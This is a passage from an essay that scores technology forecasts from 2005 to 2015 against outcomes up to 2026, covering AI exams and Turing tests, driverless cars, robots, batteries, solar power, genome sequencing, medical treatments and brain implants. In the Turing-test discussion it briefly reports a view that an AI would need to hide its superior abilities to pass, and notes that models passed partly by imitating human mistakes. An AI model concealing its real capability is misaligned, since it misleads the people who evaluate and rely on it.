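Neild and Pearson based their ladder on a person's education, with about 15 years between the GCSE and the PhD. AI covered the same range in about three years (2023 to 2026), or seven if the E grade in 2019 counts. The table's lag ratios shrink towards the PhD mainly because the events came so close together. The forecasters did not understand advanced work any better than basic work.

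Turing test results show how sudden the change was. In Jones and Bergen's 2023 test, GPT-3.5 passed as human in 20% of games, slightly less often than ELIZA, a simple chatbot from the 1960s, while the best version of GPT-4 passed in 49.7%. *People cannot distinguish GPT-4 from a human in a Turing test* (Jones and Bergen, 2024) found that judges took GPT-4 for a person 54% of the time, compared with 67% for real people. A year later, judges picked GPT-4.5 as the human over real people in a harder version of the test, which let them compare the two side by side.

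AI improved just as fast at mathematics. Five years after the DeepMind model's E grade, *System 2 thinking in OpenAI's o1-preview model* (2024) reported that o1-preview scored almost perfectly on a Dutch school-leaving exam. Only 24 students in the country made no mistakes in the 2023 exam.

For written work, whether a forecast was too optimistic or too cautious therefore depended mostly on whether its target date fell before or after about 2023. A forecast that an AI would pass school exams by 2012 was too optimistic, for example, but the AGI-09 participants were too cautious. Their median date for an AI that could pass an exam for nine-year-olds was 2030. Language models were doing well on exams for 16-year-olds by 2023, so the lag ratio is at most 14/21, or about 0.7. The participants' median date for Nobel-quality science was 2045. If the proof of the Riemann hypothesis is of that quality,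 the ratio is 17/36, or about 0.5.

The futurist Thomas Frey reached a similar conclusion about his own forecasts. In August 2016, just after the period covered here, he listed 72 things he expected to be common in ten years. In 2026 he reviewed the list and judged that he had been too optimistic about driverless cars and hyperloop trains and too timid about AI. He had predicted that AI would write books and legal documents, but not that it would program or hold long conversations. His review is an informal self-assessment, but admitting that he was too timid about AI does not make him look good as a futurist.

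### The wrong methods and the wrong order

Müller and Bostrom asked which research approaches might contribute most to human-level AI, and let respondents choose several. Cognitive science came first with 48%, followed by architectures that combine several mental abilities and algorithms drawn from neuroscience, with 42% each. Artificial neural networks got 40%, faster hardware 37% and large datasets 36%. Language models came from combining these last three. Respondents took them seriously, but few can have expected the combination to achieve so much without much help from cognitive science.

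A third of respondents also chose methods that were still unknown, and they were at least partly right. The transformer, the type of neural network behind today's language models, dates from 2017.

Opinion was most divided on whole brain emulation, which means copying a brain's structure into a computer in enough detail for the copy to behave like the original. In the AGI group, 46% chose it, but none of the most-cited authors did, and so far they have been right.

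Sandberg and Bostrom's survey asked for a milestone that would mean human-level AI was at most five years away. Ten of the 24 answers mentioned emulating a brain or matching the intelligence of an animal such as a rat, a dog or a monkey. One of those ten respondents also suggested "AI mathematicians as good as the best human mathematicians". AI went on to solve problems in advanced mathematics before anyone had emulated a mouse brain. If the proofs of 2026 meet that respondent's test, the forecast would imply human-level AI by 2031.

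Participants surveyed at AGI-09 disagreed about the order in which AI would reach milestones. *How Long Till Human-Level AI?* (Goertzel, Baum and Goertzel, 2010) quotes one who thought Nobel-quality science might come before a successful Turing test, because an AI would have to hide its superior abilities to pass as human. AI passed a short version of the Turing test first, but the participant was right about the hiding. According to UC San Diego, the models that passed did so partly by making mistakes like a person. Another participant predicted that improvements in handling language might let an AI pass a school exam while it was still less intelligent than a child of eight or nine. This accurately described GPT-3.5, which did well on GCSE physics but got only 45.2% of 5,000 calculations right in Yeadon and Hardy's test.

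Most of the AGI-09 participants also doubted that an extra $100 billion a year would help much, and several thought it would slow research down. They expected progress to depend on a few gifted theorists. AI companies have since spent on that scale, mostly on computing power, and their models improved quickly as they did. New ideas such as the transformer also mattered, but the participants were wrong to think money would achieve little.

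Many forecasters also expected robots to do housework long before AI could do professional work. Neild and Pearson predicted that robots would clean, tidy, fetch and carry at home in 2013–2017, the same years in which they expected an AI to earn a degree and well before they expected one to earn a PhD. No robot on sale can yet do all these chores reliably in an ordinary home, so the lag ratio is at least 2.1.

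As BT's futurologist, Pearson predicted at a press briefing covered by Silicon Republic that AI would surpass human intelligence within ten years and take over people's intellectual tasks. He expected human intellect to become less valuable and empathy more so, until a nurse might matter more than a consultant. He was at least a decade too early, but he saw that AI might threaten highly paid desk work before hands-on care.

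## Self-driving cars, robots, solar panels and batteries

Forecasters overestimated how quickly driverless cars would spread and underestimated progress in solar panels and batteries. Driverless taxis arrived only a few years later than Google expected, but they account for about 0.01% of US driving, while McKinsey had assumed at least 5% of all driving by 2025. Solar panels spread much faster than the International Energy Agency expected, and battery prices fell faster than McKinsey expected.

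### Promises of driverless cars

In September 2012 Sergey Brin, a co-founder of Google, said ordinary people would be able to use self-driving cars within five years. Nissan announced in August 2013 that it would sell several self-driving models by 2020. In March 2015 Chris Urmson, who led Google's project, said his team was committed to making sure that his 11-year-old son, who could get a driving licence in four and a half years, wouldn't need one. In December 2015 Elon Musk, the head of Tesla, predicted "complete autonomy" in about two years.

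Google's project became a separate company, Waymo, in 2016. In October 2020, Waymo opened a paid taxi service to the public near Phoenix, Arizona, with no one at the wheel. The table uses that date for the first driverless service.

| Forecast | Made | Due | What happened | Lag ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BT: fully auto-piloted cars | 2005 | 2016–2020 | Waymo's public service in 2020 | 1.2, or at least 1.6 if the cars must be able to drive anywhere |
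| Brin: ordinary people can use driverless cars | 2012 | 2017 | Waymo's public service in 2020 | 1.6 |
| Nissan: several self-driving models on sale | 2013 | 2020 | Nissan's cars still need a driver | At least 1.9 |
| Urmson: his son needs no licence | 2015 | Late 2019 | Phoenix suburbs in 2020, San Francisco in 2024 | 1.2 or 2.1 |
| Musk: complete autonomy | 2015 | 2017 | A few Tesla taxis without safety staff in 2026 | At least 5.5 |

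Neild and Pearson, who worked for a telephone company, made a more accurate forecast than Brin did seven years later. Musk's forecast was the least accurate. Tesla's taxis operated only in Austin in 2026, and most still had a person on board for safety, according to InsideEVs' *Waymo Has Doubled Its Weekly Ridership In Under A Year*.

Other companies made similar promises. In *Predictions Scorecard, 2021 January 01*, the roboticist Rodney Brooks (2021) reviewed 21 forecasts about driverless vehicles that he had found in March 2017. By the start of 2021, 12 had passed their dates without coming true. The other nine were not yet due, and none had come true.

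### Does a car with remote helpers count?

Brooks did not count Waymo's 2020 service as driverless, because people watched the cars remotely and Waymo would not say whether each person watched more than one car. If every taxi needs its own remote monitor, the service still needs one worker per car, as a taxi with a driver does.

Newer data from California's regulator largely rebut this objection. *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026) reports that Waymo's remote staff helped its cars there 161,824 times between July and September 2026, or about 73 times an hour and 4 times per 100 rides. Waymo had more than 2,100 cars in San Francisco and Los Angeles around then, according to Bloomberg figures cited in *4 Millionen Fahrten pro Monat* (Herger, 2026). Each car needed help about once every 29 hours, far too rarely to occupy a person full time.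 The regulator's count doesn't show how many staff watch without stepping in, but the cars do nearly all the driving.

In January 2018 Brooks predicted that, before 2032, no driverless taxi service in a major US city would let passengers choose any pick-up and drop-off point, even within a limited area. Waymo opened such a service to everyone in San Francisco in June 2024. If a service that relies on remote help counts, Brooks was about seven and a half years too cautious. His forecast is too recent for the sample, but it shows that someone who knew how badly the optimists had done could still get the date wrong.

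### A ten-thousandth of the traffic

By September 2026 Waymo's service covered 14 cities (Compton 2026, *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities*). It had roughly 4,000 cars in October (Stumpf 2026, *Waymo Plans To Have 20,000 Cars By The End Of 2027*). Each week in November, they made more than half a million trips and drove about 6 million miles, according to the forecasting company FutureSearch.

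Americans drive about 3.3 trillion miles a year, or 63 billion a week, so Waymo's share is about 0.01%. McKinsey's 2013 report assumed that computers could do 5% to 20% of all driving in 2025, which is about 500 to 2,000 times Waymo's share. This comparison uses Waymo's mileage from late 2026, which is higher than in 2025. McKinsey's range was also for the whole world, where the driverless share is probably lower still.

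Including other companies' taxis would not change the result much. Tesla owners drive a few billion miles a year while supervising software that steers and brakes. Counting those miles would raise the US share to around 0.1%, still far below 5%.

The 2015 survey's forecast that a tenth of the cars on US roads would be driverless missed by an even larger factor. The miss would be smaller if measured in miles instead of cars, because a Waymo taxi drives about 1,500 miles a week, seven times as far as the average US vehicle. But Hubbard found that 47.9% of Waymo's miles in California had no passenger aboard, up from 41.1% in the previous quarter.

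McKinsey was wrong about how many self-driving cars there would be, but it did much better on safety, where it had assumed they would have 70% to 90% fewer accidents. Waymo compared its first 270 million driverless miles with human driving in the same five metropolitan areas and reported 82% fewer injury crashes. That result falls within McKinsey's range, although Waymo did the analysis itself and injury crashes are only one kind of accident.

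*No Ordinary Disruption*, a 2015 book by three McKinsey directors, said the "driverless revolution" could be "well underway" by 2025 (summarised for Fortune in VanderMey, 2015, *The 12 disruptive tech trends you need to know*). That wording is too vague to score, because someone in San Francisco might agree with it, while most Americans have never seen a driverless car.

Forecasts about driverless cars are still too optimistic. Waymo said in its *2025 year in review* (2025) that it was on a path to a million rides a week by the end of 2026. It announced 500,000 rides a week in March 2026, and in mid-November a spokesperson still put the figure at "over half a million".

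### Robots

Neild and Pearson were right about the total number of robots and wrong about robots shaped like people.

| BT entry | Dates | What happened | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Industrial robots pass 1 million | 2006–2010 | Passed in about 2008 | On time, lag ratio 1.0 |
| Domestic robots pass 4 million | 2006–2010 | One company had sold more than 5 million by the end of 2010 | On time |
| Totally automated factories | 2006–2010 | The Japanese company Fanuc had one by 2001 | No credit |
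| Android robots used for factory jobs | 2011–2015 | Robots with two arms and a head in Japan by 2015, walking robots in trials from about 2024 | Disputable |
| Androids form 10% of population | 2016–2020 | A few thousand at most in 2020 | Lag ratio at least 1.6 |

The domestic robots were mostly vacuum cleaners. Brooks co-founded iRobot, the company in the table, which makes the Roomba. Neild and Pearson also forecast robots that could clean, wash, fetch and carry in hospitals (2008–2012), then in offices (2011–2015) and finally in homes (2013–2017). Hospitals already had delivery robots in 2005, but the household version is still not available.

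Whether factory androids arrived on time depends on whether an android needs legs. By 2015 the Japanese company Glory had robots with a head, two arms and a wheeled base working on an assembly line. If these count, the forecast was on time. If an android has to walk, the lag ratio is 19/8, or 2.4, even if we count the first serious factory trials, in about 2024, as fulfilling the forecast.

BT's android forecast implied more than 700 million androids worldwide, but market researchers estimate that manufacturers shipped between 13,000 and 18,000 humanoid robots in 2025. Even if all of those had existed in 2020, the forecast would have been about 40,000 times too high. This is the largest measurable miss in the sample, larger than the miss on driverless cars. Shipments are growing fast from this tiny base, but many buyers are laboratories and showrooms.

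*No Ordinary Disruption* more modestly forecast that annual revenue from industrial robots would exceed $40 billion by 2020. Manufacturers sold about $13 billion worth of robots that year, but including software and installation roughly triples that figure, so the forecast was nearly right if it referred to complete systems. The book also noted that robot sales grew 170% between 2009 and 2011, but much of that growth was a recovery from the 2009 recession, when sales collapsed. Between 2011 and 2024, annual unit sales grew by only about 9% a year.

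### Batteries

In 2012, McKinsey Quarterly's *Battery technology charges ahead* forecast that the price of car battery packs would fall from $500–600 per kilowatt-hour to about $200 in 2020 and $160 in 2025. McKinsey based the forecast on a bottom-up model of what a pack should cost.

Because lower prices are better, the shortfall factor is the actual price divided by the forecast. It was 0.7 in 2020, when BloombergNEF's average was $137, and 0.6 in 2025. The average for all batteries fell to $156 in 2019, below the $160 that McKinsey forecast for 2025. That took seven years instead of thirteen, so the lag ratio is about 0.5. If McKinsey meant 2012 dollars, its $160 equals about $224 in 2025 dollars, and the factor for 2025 drops to 0.44.

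*No Ordinary Disruption* was even more cautious, predicting that the price of battery packs could fall by a third in ten years. BloombergNEF put the average at $350 in 2015, so a fall of a third would have brought it to about $233 in 2025. The actual average for all batteries that year was $108, a fall of 69% and a shortfall factor of 0.46. The book's forecast was well above the $160 McKinsey had published three years earlier, although prices had dropped a long way in the meantime.

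In 2012 the US Department of Energy set a target of cutting electric-car battery costs to $125 per kilowatt-hour by 2022, which proved slightly too ambitious. BloombergNEF's average battery price for fully electric cars was $138 in 2022 and fell below $125 in 2024, which gives a shortfall factor of 1.1 and a lag ratio of 1.2. The target was a goal for researchers, and the department measured cost differently from BloombergNEF, but its engineers evidently thought a much lower price was possible.

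McKerracher's *New Record Lows for Battery Prices* reports that the average price of lithium-ion battery packs fell from $1,474 per kilowatt-hour in 2010 to $108 in 2025. That works out at 16% a year. The price rose by 5% to $117 in 2026, only the second annual rise since 2010, according to Kothari's *EV And Energy Storage Battery Prices Shot Up For The First Time*. EconoTimes' *Lithium-Ion Battery Pack Costs Rise 5% to $117 per Kilowatt-Hour in 2026* (2026) gives the 2025 price as $111 instead of $108, probably because BloombergNEF restates old prices in current dollars.

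Kothari attributes the rise to trade barriers and to demand for batteries that store electricity for power grids and data centres. BloombergNEF expects installations of such storage to grow by 45% in 2026 (Colthorpe, 2026, *Global energy storage deployments will see 45% year-on-year ‘growth surge’ in 2026*). Tariffs helped push the average price in North America up to $145, compared with $88 in China. McKinsey's forecast of $160 is therefore fairly accurate for North America, although the $145 price came a year after the forecast's target date.

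### Solar panels

The International Energy Agency, which advises governments on energy, published a plan for solar panels in 2010. It envisaged about 210 gigawatts of panels worldwide in 2020, 900 in 2030 and 3,000 in 2050. The 2020 figure was about 30% of the actual total, which was between 710 and 770 gigawatts, depending on how one counts. The world probably passed 3,000 gigawatts, measured by the panels' rated output, in 2026. That was 24 years early, after about 40% of the time the plan had allowed.

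The IEA was also too cautious about cost. Its plan put the price of a large solar installation at $1,800 per kilowatt in 2020, but the actual average was about $900, half the forecast.

The agency calls such figures scenarios because they depend on what governments do. But the 2010 plan already assumed strong support for solar power, so underestimating that support can't explain the whole error. The agency's figure for electricity generated was closer than its figure for capacity installed. It expected 3,000 gigawatts of panels to generate 4,500 terawatt-hours a year, but the world's panels generated only about 2,800 terawatt-hours in 2025, partly because many of them are in less sunny places.

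Kurzweil made the opposite mistake. In a television interview in February 2011, he said that solar energy had been doubling every two years for twenty years and needed only eight more doublings, or 16 years, to meet all the world's energy needs. The forecast isn't due until 2027, so it gets no score, but at the rate he described, solar power would have supplied half of the world's energy by 2025. It supplied about 9% of the world's electricity that year, and between 2% and 4% of all energy, depending on how one compares electricity with fuel.

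Kurzweil overestimated both solar power's growth rate and its starting share of energy. Solar generation grew about 43-fold between 2011 and 2025. That is 5.4 doublings, or one every 2.6 years, instead of the seven he forecast, and it accounts for a factor of three in the shortfall. His starting share accounts for the rest. Eight doublings multiply a quantity by 256, so solar power would have needed a share of about 0.4% in 2011 to reach 100%. It had roughly that share of electricity, but at most about 0.1% of all energy.

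In 2011 Greenpeace and the European solar industry's association published three scenarios for solar power. The most ambitious put capacity at about 690 gigawatts in 2020, very close to the actual figure, and the middle one was only half as high. Even solar power's campaigners and sellers therefore underestimated it in all but their most ambitious scenario. Optimists erred in both directions, with McKinsey too cautious about batteries and Kurzweil too hopeful about solar power, while the IEA was far too cautious.

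### Why the results differ

Factories make huge numbers of nearly identical solar panels and battery cells, so an improvement to the production line makes every later unit cheaper. Costs tend to fall as total output grows, a pattern called Wright's law. Manufacturers could also sell the early, expensive versions, and those sales funded further improvements. Solar panels powered satellites and calculators long before they could compete with coal, and laptop makers bought the kind of batteries that later went into cars.

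A car that drives itself 99% of the time still needs a driver, so it has no market as a driverless taxi. The remaining 1% also takes much longer to test. Human drivers in the United States have about 1.2 fatal accidents per 100 million miles. If a car covers *n* miles without a fatal accident, we can be 95% confident that its true rate is below 3/*n* per mile. Showing that it is no worse than a human therefore takes 3 / (1.2 × 10^−8), or 250 million miles, and more if a fatal accident happens during the test. Google's cars had driven about a million miles when Urmson spoke about his son. Waymo passed 250 million driverless miles in 2026.

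Accidents that cause injuries are far more common, so Waymo could show an advantage in those much earlier. Brooks noted that even some "pretty common aspects of normal driving" had been enough to delay the companies.

In contrast to manufacturing, more output did not visibly reduce how often Waymo's self-driving cars needed remote help. Hubbard found that the company's cars in California drove 18% more miles in the third quarter of 2026 than in the second, but needed help equally often, 4.9 times per 1,000 miles. Two quarters are too short a period to establish a trend, and Waymo was expanding into new areas, which may be harder to drive in.

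The same distinction explains most of the results for robots. A robot vacuum that gets stuck under a sofa does no harm, and an industrial robot repeats one task behind a fence. Companies sold millions of both on schedule. A humanoid household robot would have to handle stairs, pets, glassware and small children, and its mistakes could injure someone.

Driverless taxis may now become more like a factory product, because Waymo can copy its software to each new car for almost nothing. Stumpf reports that Waymo aims to have 20,000 cars by the end of 2027, five times as many as in October 2026. At the same mileage per car, that fleet would do only about 0.05% of US driving.

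## Biotechnology and medicine

Forecasts about the tools of biology, such as machines that read DNA, were nearly right, but forecasts about treatments were much too hopeful. The price of reading a genome fell about as far as the boldest forecasts predicted, at most a few years late. But doctors still can't routinely offer the stem-cell cures, home-grown organs or new teeth that Neild and Pearson expected by 2017. Forecasters also missed some of the most important medical advances since 2005, so their failed forecasts alone understate how much biology advanced.

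### The cost of reading DNA

The best record of sequencing costs comes from the US National Human Genome Research Institute (NHGRI), which collected figures from the laboratories it funded. Wetterstrand and LoTempio give the full series in *The NHGRI Genome Sequencing Cost Curve*.

| Period | Cost of one human genome | Fall | Average time to halve |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2001 to October 2007 | $95.3 million to $7.1 million | 13-fold | 20 months |
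| October 2007 to October 2011 | $7.1 million to $7,743 | 920-fold | 5 months |
| October 2011 to May 2022 | $7,743 to $562 | 14-fold | 34 months |

The cost fell sharply after 2007 because laboratories replaced machines that read at most 96 DNA fragments at a time with machines that read millions. The new machines read shorter fragments, so laboratories had to read each part of the genome about 30 times instead of six to get a reliable result. Because of this extra reading, the cost of a genome fell less than the cost of raw DNA letters in those four years, 920-fold compared with about 4,400-fold for a million letters.

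Progress then slowed as one company, Illumina, came to dominate the market. Much of the later fall came in 2015, when laboratories began using a faster Illumina machine and the cost dropped from $4,211 in April to $1,363 in July.

Neild and Pearson forecast "Listing of individual's DNA for $1" for 2016–2020. They specified ten million key base pairs, about one three-hundredth of a genome, so their forecast corresponds to about $300 for a whole genome. NHGRI's figures for 2018, the midpoint of the forecast period, average about $1,390 per genome, or about $4.60 for ten million base pairs at the same rate. Illumina's $200 genome, which reached laboratories in 2023, lowered that to 67 cents, a lag ratio of 1.4.

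Other interpretations of the entry give different verdicts. If one pass over the DNA is enough, the ratio is 0.5, because laboratories could read ten million letters once for 90 cents in October 2011. However, an error rate of 1% would have put 100,000 mistakes in the list. If the forecast means the price a customer pays, it is still open, with a ratio of at least 1.6, because collecting and preparing a sample costs more than $1 however little DNA the machine reads.

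Neild and Pearson's forecast was still a good one for 2005. The cost of sequencing a genome had been halving about every 18 months, and continuing that trend would have given about $40,000 in 2018. That figure would have been too high by a factor of almost 30, while theirs was too low by a factor of less than 5.

By 2013 extrapolation would have failed in the other direction, by predicting too large a fall in the cost of sequencing. According to a summary by the website Digital Wellbeing, McKinsey's 2013 report said that sequencing speed per dollar was doubling every ten months. At that rate, a genome that cost $5,671 in January 2013 would have cost 26 cents in 2025. McKinsey instead expected a $100 genome, sequenced in an hour, within about a decade, which required the cost to halve only every two years.

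McKinsey forecast the price correctly. The Californian company Ultima Genomics announced a $100 genome in 2022, according to the trade magazine GEN, and began selling its machine in 2024, a lag ratio of 0.9 against McKinsey's 2025 horizon. The company cut the price to $80 a year later, according to The Scientist's *High-Throughput and Cost-Effective Sequencing Takes Center Stage*, and announced a $60 genome in October 2026 (Ultima Genomics, 2026). A rival, Element Biosciences, unveiled a smaller machine that sequences a genome for $100 in February 2026 (Human Progress, 2026).

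The forecast failed overall, and its one-hour target was wrong. Ultima's first machine took just under 20 hours per run, though it processed many genomes together. The record for sequencing a single genome, set by a team in Boston in 2025, is nearly four hours.

These sellers' prices are also not directly comparable with NHGRI's costs. They usually cover only the chemicals and other supplies for a run, while NHGRI includes labour, overheads and a share of the machine's cost. Neither covers interpreting the results, which NHGRI's *Cost Categories* lists as an excluded expense. Customers pay much more than Ultima's figure; in August 2026 Human Longevity (2026) began offering a clinical-grade genome for $599, ten times as much.

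Cheap sequencing also spread more slowly than Neild and Pearson expected. They forecast gene-sequencing chips "in every GP surgery" for 2011–2015, but family doctors still send samples to a laboratory, so the wait will be at least 2.6 times as long as forecast. Their forecast for synthetic DNA was more accurate. They expected the "first bacterium assembled from scratch" in 2008–2012, and in 2010 the J. Craig Venter Institute put a chemically synthesized genome into a bacterial cell. The timing was right, but the forecast was only partly met because the rest of the cell was natural.

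### Five treatments

BT's forecasts for treatments did much worse. The table gives the closest result to each forecast. The lag ratios are minimums for the full claim, which for organs means a solid organ such as a kidney or liver.

| BT entry | Dates | Nearest result | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetes cure via stem cell research | 2008–2012 | 10 of 12 patients off insulin after a year, published in 2025 | Partial; at least 4.2 |
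| Replacement organs grown from a person's own tissues | 2011–2015 | Vaginas grown for four teenagers, published in 2014 | Partial; at least 2.6 |
| Organs printed from layers of cells | 2013–2017 | An outer ear in 2022, a windpipe in 2023 and a cornea in 2025, each in a first patient | Partial; at least 2.1 |
| Tooth regeneration | 2011–2015 | A safety trial in 30 men, begun in 2024 | Still open; at least 2.6 |
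| Gene therapy generates new hair cells in humans | 2013–2017 | A gene therapy that repairs existing hair cells, tested in 24 children and approved in 2026 | Partial; at least 2.1 |

The diabetes treatment is the closest to a cure. In type 1 diabetes, the immune system destroys the cells in the pancreas that make insulin. The drug company Vertex developed a treatment, zimislecel, that replaces them with cells grown from stem cells. *Stem Cell-Derived, Fully Differentiated Islets for Type 1 Diabetes* reports a trial in which the 12 patients who received a full dose had no severe attacks of low blood sugar, and ten of them no longer used insulin after a year. Two trial participants died, one of meningitis and one of a dementia that had begun before the treatment.

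Patients exchange one long-term treatment for another, because they must take drugs that suppress their immune systems and raise the risk of infection. Vertex also tested cells inside a protective device but dropped that version because it did not work well enough (Vertex, 2025). The company planned to apply for approval of zimislecel in 2026, but Close Concerns, a firm that follows the diabetes industry, reported that Vertex had enrolled all 52 people for the full trial and then postponed dosing while it analysed its manufacturing. The only comparable approved treatment, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025), is donislecel, which does not count because it uses cells from dead donors. Even if ten patients coming off insulin amounts to a cure, the lag ratio is 4.0, and the treatment does not address type 2 diabetes, which is far more common.

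On the loosest reading, the forecast of organs grown from a patient's own tissue had already come true by 2005. Starting in 1999, surgeons in Boston implanted bladder tissue grown from patients' own cells, and in 2006 they reported good results in seven patients. A later trial in ten children found several serious complications and no improvement in bladder capacity. The four teenagers in the table did well for years, but vaginas and bladders have thin walls that nearby blood vessels can supply. A kidney needs its own dense network of vessels, and nobody has grown a kidney for a patient. The surgeon Paolo Macchiarini's artificial windpipes, seeded with patients' cells, looked like a success in 2011, but most of the recipients died, and a Swedish court later convicted him of gross assault.

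Printing has the same limit. The ear, the windpipe and the cornea are all thin or made largely of cartilage, which needs little blood. If an outer ear counts as an organ, the lag ratio is 1.7.

Neild and Pearson listed tooth regeneration twice, once as a "gene-gel" that would regrow natural teeth on demand. The Japanese company Toregem is instead testing an antibody that blocks a protein which stops teeth from growing. Its trial at Kyoto University Hospital, in men with at least one missing tooth, was designed mainly to check safety. The company hopes to sell the treatment around 2030, first for people born without some of their teeth. If it meets that date, the lag ratio will be about 3.

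Whether the hearing forecast came true depends on its exact wording. People do not regrow the hair cells in the inner ear that turn sound into nerve signals. In 2014, within two years of the forecast's midpoint, the drug company Novartis began testing a gene therapy meant to generate new ones. About 20 people received it, and their hearing did not recover.

The gene therapy that eventually worked, Otarmeni, does something easier. Children with two faulty copies of the OTOF gene lack a protein that their hair cells need to pass on signals. Surgeons infuse a working copy of the gene into the inner ear. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) reports that hearing improved in 80% of the 20 children whose results it could assess. With longer follow-up, 42% reached normal hearing, according to UW Otolaryngology's *FDA Approves First and Only Gene Therapy for Genetic Hearing Loss*. The FDA approved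 the therapy on 23 April 2026 (HHS, *WTAS*, 2026), and continued approval may depend on evidence that the benefit lasts.

A forecast of "gene therapy for deafness" would therefore have come true, with a lag ratio of 2.1 at approval. But OTOF mutations cause only 2% to 8% of inherited deafness that occurs without other symptoms. Most older people with hearing loss have lost hair cells, which Otarmeni can't replace.

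### What the forecasters left out

BT's list has no entry for gene editing, RNA vaccines or obesity drugs of the kind now in use. The work behind each had begun by 2005, and some people may still have expected them.

By 2005 researchers had corrected a faulty gene in human cells with custom-made proteins that cut DNA, but these proteins were slow and expensive to design. CRISPR, which scientists adapted from a bacterial defence system in 2012, made editing cheap because a short piece of RNA guides the cut. British regulators approved the first CRISPR treatment (PharmaVoice), Casgevy, in November 2023. Doctors remove a patient's blood stem cells, edit a specific region of the BCL11A gene and return the cells. According to the law firm Goodwin (2025), the treatment is for people aged 12 and over with severe sickle cell disease or β-thalassaemia, another inherited blood disorder.

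Once CRISPR existed, people in the field did forecast when it would be used. In November 2015 the company Editas said it hoped to begin testing a CRISPR treatment for a form of blindness in people in 2017. It treated its first patient in 2020, a lag ratio of 2.5. The 2017 date was too optimistic for Editas's own treatment, but it would have been too cautious as a forecast for the whole field, since doctors in China put CRISPR-edited cells into a lung cancer patient in October 2016.

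The timing was even closer for RNA vaccines. In August 2005, the month BT published its list, Katalin Karikó and Drew Weissman reported that changing one of RNA's building blocks stopped it from provoking a harmful immune reaction. This helped make messenger RNA, which carries the instructions for making a protein, practical for use in vaccines. Regulators authorised the first such vaccine, against COVID-19, in December 2020, after a trial of about 43,000 people. Neild and Pearson listed a "global epidemic" among their wild cards and gave 2020 as the date. This shouldn't count as a correct forecast of the year, because 2020 was the earliest possible date for an event that could happen at almost any time, and they gave 2005 for a virus that kills 100 million people.

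In 2005 the journal *Science* included how to predict the shapes of proteins in a list of 125 big open questions, but did not forecast when it would be solved. DeepMind's AlphaFold largely solved the problem for single proteins in 2020. The most similar BT forecast was for a computer emulation of a living thing "using protein emulation" in the 2030s, which is far more ambitious and not yet due.

Obesity drugs are the only advance in this group with usable forecasts. James Watson gave fifty years, and Kurzweil five to ten, for a drug that would let people eat freely without gaining weight. Nobody sells such a drug, so Kurzweil's lag ratio is at least 2.8 if his forecast is taken literally. GLP-1 drugs, which imitate a gut hormone, work largely by making people want to eat less. The United States approved one of them, semaglutide, for obesity in 2021. If it is close enough to the drug they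 forecast, Kurzweil's ratio is 2.1 and Watson's, also counted from 2005, is 0.3. In a trial of nearly 2,000 people, those taking semaglutide lost 15% of their weight in 68 weeks, compared with 2% for those on a placebo.

Forecasters in 2005 could have foreseen GLP-1 drugs for weight loss, since the first GLP-1 drug went on sale for diabetes that spring. Neild and Pearson instead forecast "computer controlled hunger suppressants" for 2013–2017. That forecast came true in January 2015, when the FDA approved an implant that reduces hunger by blocking signals in a nerve to the stomach, but few people bought it.

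These advances had no forecast date, so they have no lag ratio and can't offset the failures in the table. A scorecard of dated forecasts measures how well people predicted which treatments would come and when, not how much medicine improved.

### From laboratory to approval

A new drug normally goes through three phases of human trials. Phase 1 mainly tests safety in a small group, phase 2 looks for signs that the drug works, and phase 3 compares it with a placebo or the usual treatment in a larger group. BIO, the American biotechnology industry's trade association, and its partners measured how long each stage took and how often drugs passed it between 2011 and 2020. The last two columns follow from their figures.

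| Stage | Average length | Drugs that pass | Chance of approval from the start of the stage | Average time to approval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phase 1 | 2.3 years | 52% | 8% | 10.5 years |
| Phase 2 | 3.6 years | 29% | 15% | 8.2 years |
| Phase 3 | 3.3 years | 58% | 52% | 4.6 years |
| Regulator's review | 1.3 years | 91% | 91% | 1.3 years |

A study at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology estimated a higher chance of approval from phase 1, about 14%, using data from 2000 to 2015 and a different method of tracing drugs through the phases.

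A treatment entering phase 1 has an 8% chance of ever being approved, and about half of the successes take longer than ten years. A forecast made at that point that the treatment will be approved within ten years therefore has roughly a 4% chance of coming true. If 17 such treatments started at once, there would be an even chance that at least one would be approved in time, provided their chances were independent, but treatments based on the same mistaken idea fail together. A forecast that a single named drug will be approved is more likely than not to come true only once the drug has reached phase 3.

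Most of BT's treatments were not in human trials in 2005. A widely used industry estimate from 2010 adds another five or six years for finding a drug and preparing it for phase 1, for a total of about 16 years. The diabetes cure needed even longer. Researchers at Harvard published a method for making large numbers of insulin-producing cells from stem cells in 2014, two years after the end of BT's band, and the first patient received zimislecel in 2021.

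Some treatments move faster. Casgevy took 11 years from the invention of CRISPR gene editing to approval, with less than five of them in human trials, partly because a single gene controls the relevant change in the blood and doctors could measure the effect within months. The COVID-19 vaccines took 11 months from publication of the virus's genome, because companies overlapped the trial phases, governments paid for factories in advance and infections were so common that results came quickly. In 2025 doctors in Philadelphia treated a baby with a CRISPR therapy that had been designed for that one patient in about six months. An article in BioPharma Dive's *Gene Therapy* suggests that the case could be a blueprint for treating other extremely rare diseases. The case is less useful as a model for common conditions, where regulators want evidence from many patients.

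Faster regulatory review saves only a small part of the time between discovery and treatment. The FDA approved Otarmeni 61 days after its maker, Regeneron, applied, which was a little over a year faster than the average review. Scientists had identified the OTOF gene in 1999, 27 years before the approval.

An average successful treatment that began in the laboratory in 2005 would have reached patients in about 2021. Development time is therefore enough to explain why the treatments BT forecast for 2008 to 2017 missed their dates, but not why they are still unavailable in 2026. For solid organs and new hair cells, researchers have not yet found a method that works well enough to take through the three phases of clinical trials.

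## Brain implants and brain simulation

Brain implants have made more progress than brain simulations, but both fell well short of the forecasts. A paralysed man has used an implant to talk to his family and keep a full-time job, but Intel's researchers had expected consumers to control their computers with brain implants by 2020. In 2009 the neuroscientist Henry Markram said it was possible to build a human brain in a computer within ten years, but researchers still can't simulate everything that a worm with 300 neurons does.

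### From neurons to words

Neurons signal each other with brief electrical pulses. In many American trials, surgeons press arrays of needle-shaped electrodes into the motor cortex, the part of the brain that controls movement. Each array is a few millimetres wide and has dozens of electrodes, which pick up pulses from the neurons nearest their tips. A computer counts the pulses at each electrode many times a second. The participant tries to make particular movements on cue, and a neural network learns which pattern of counts goes with which movement.

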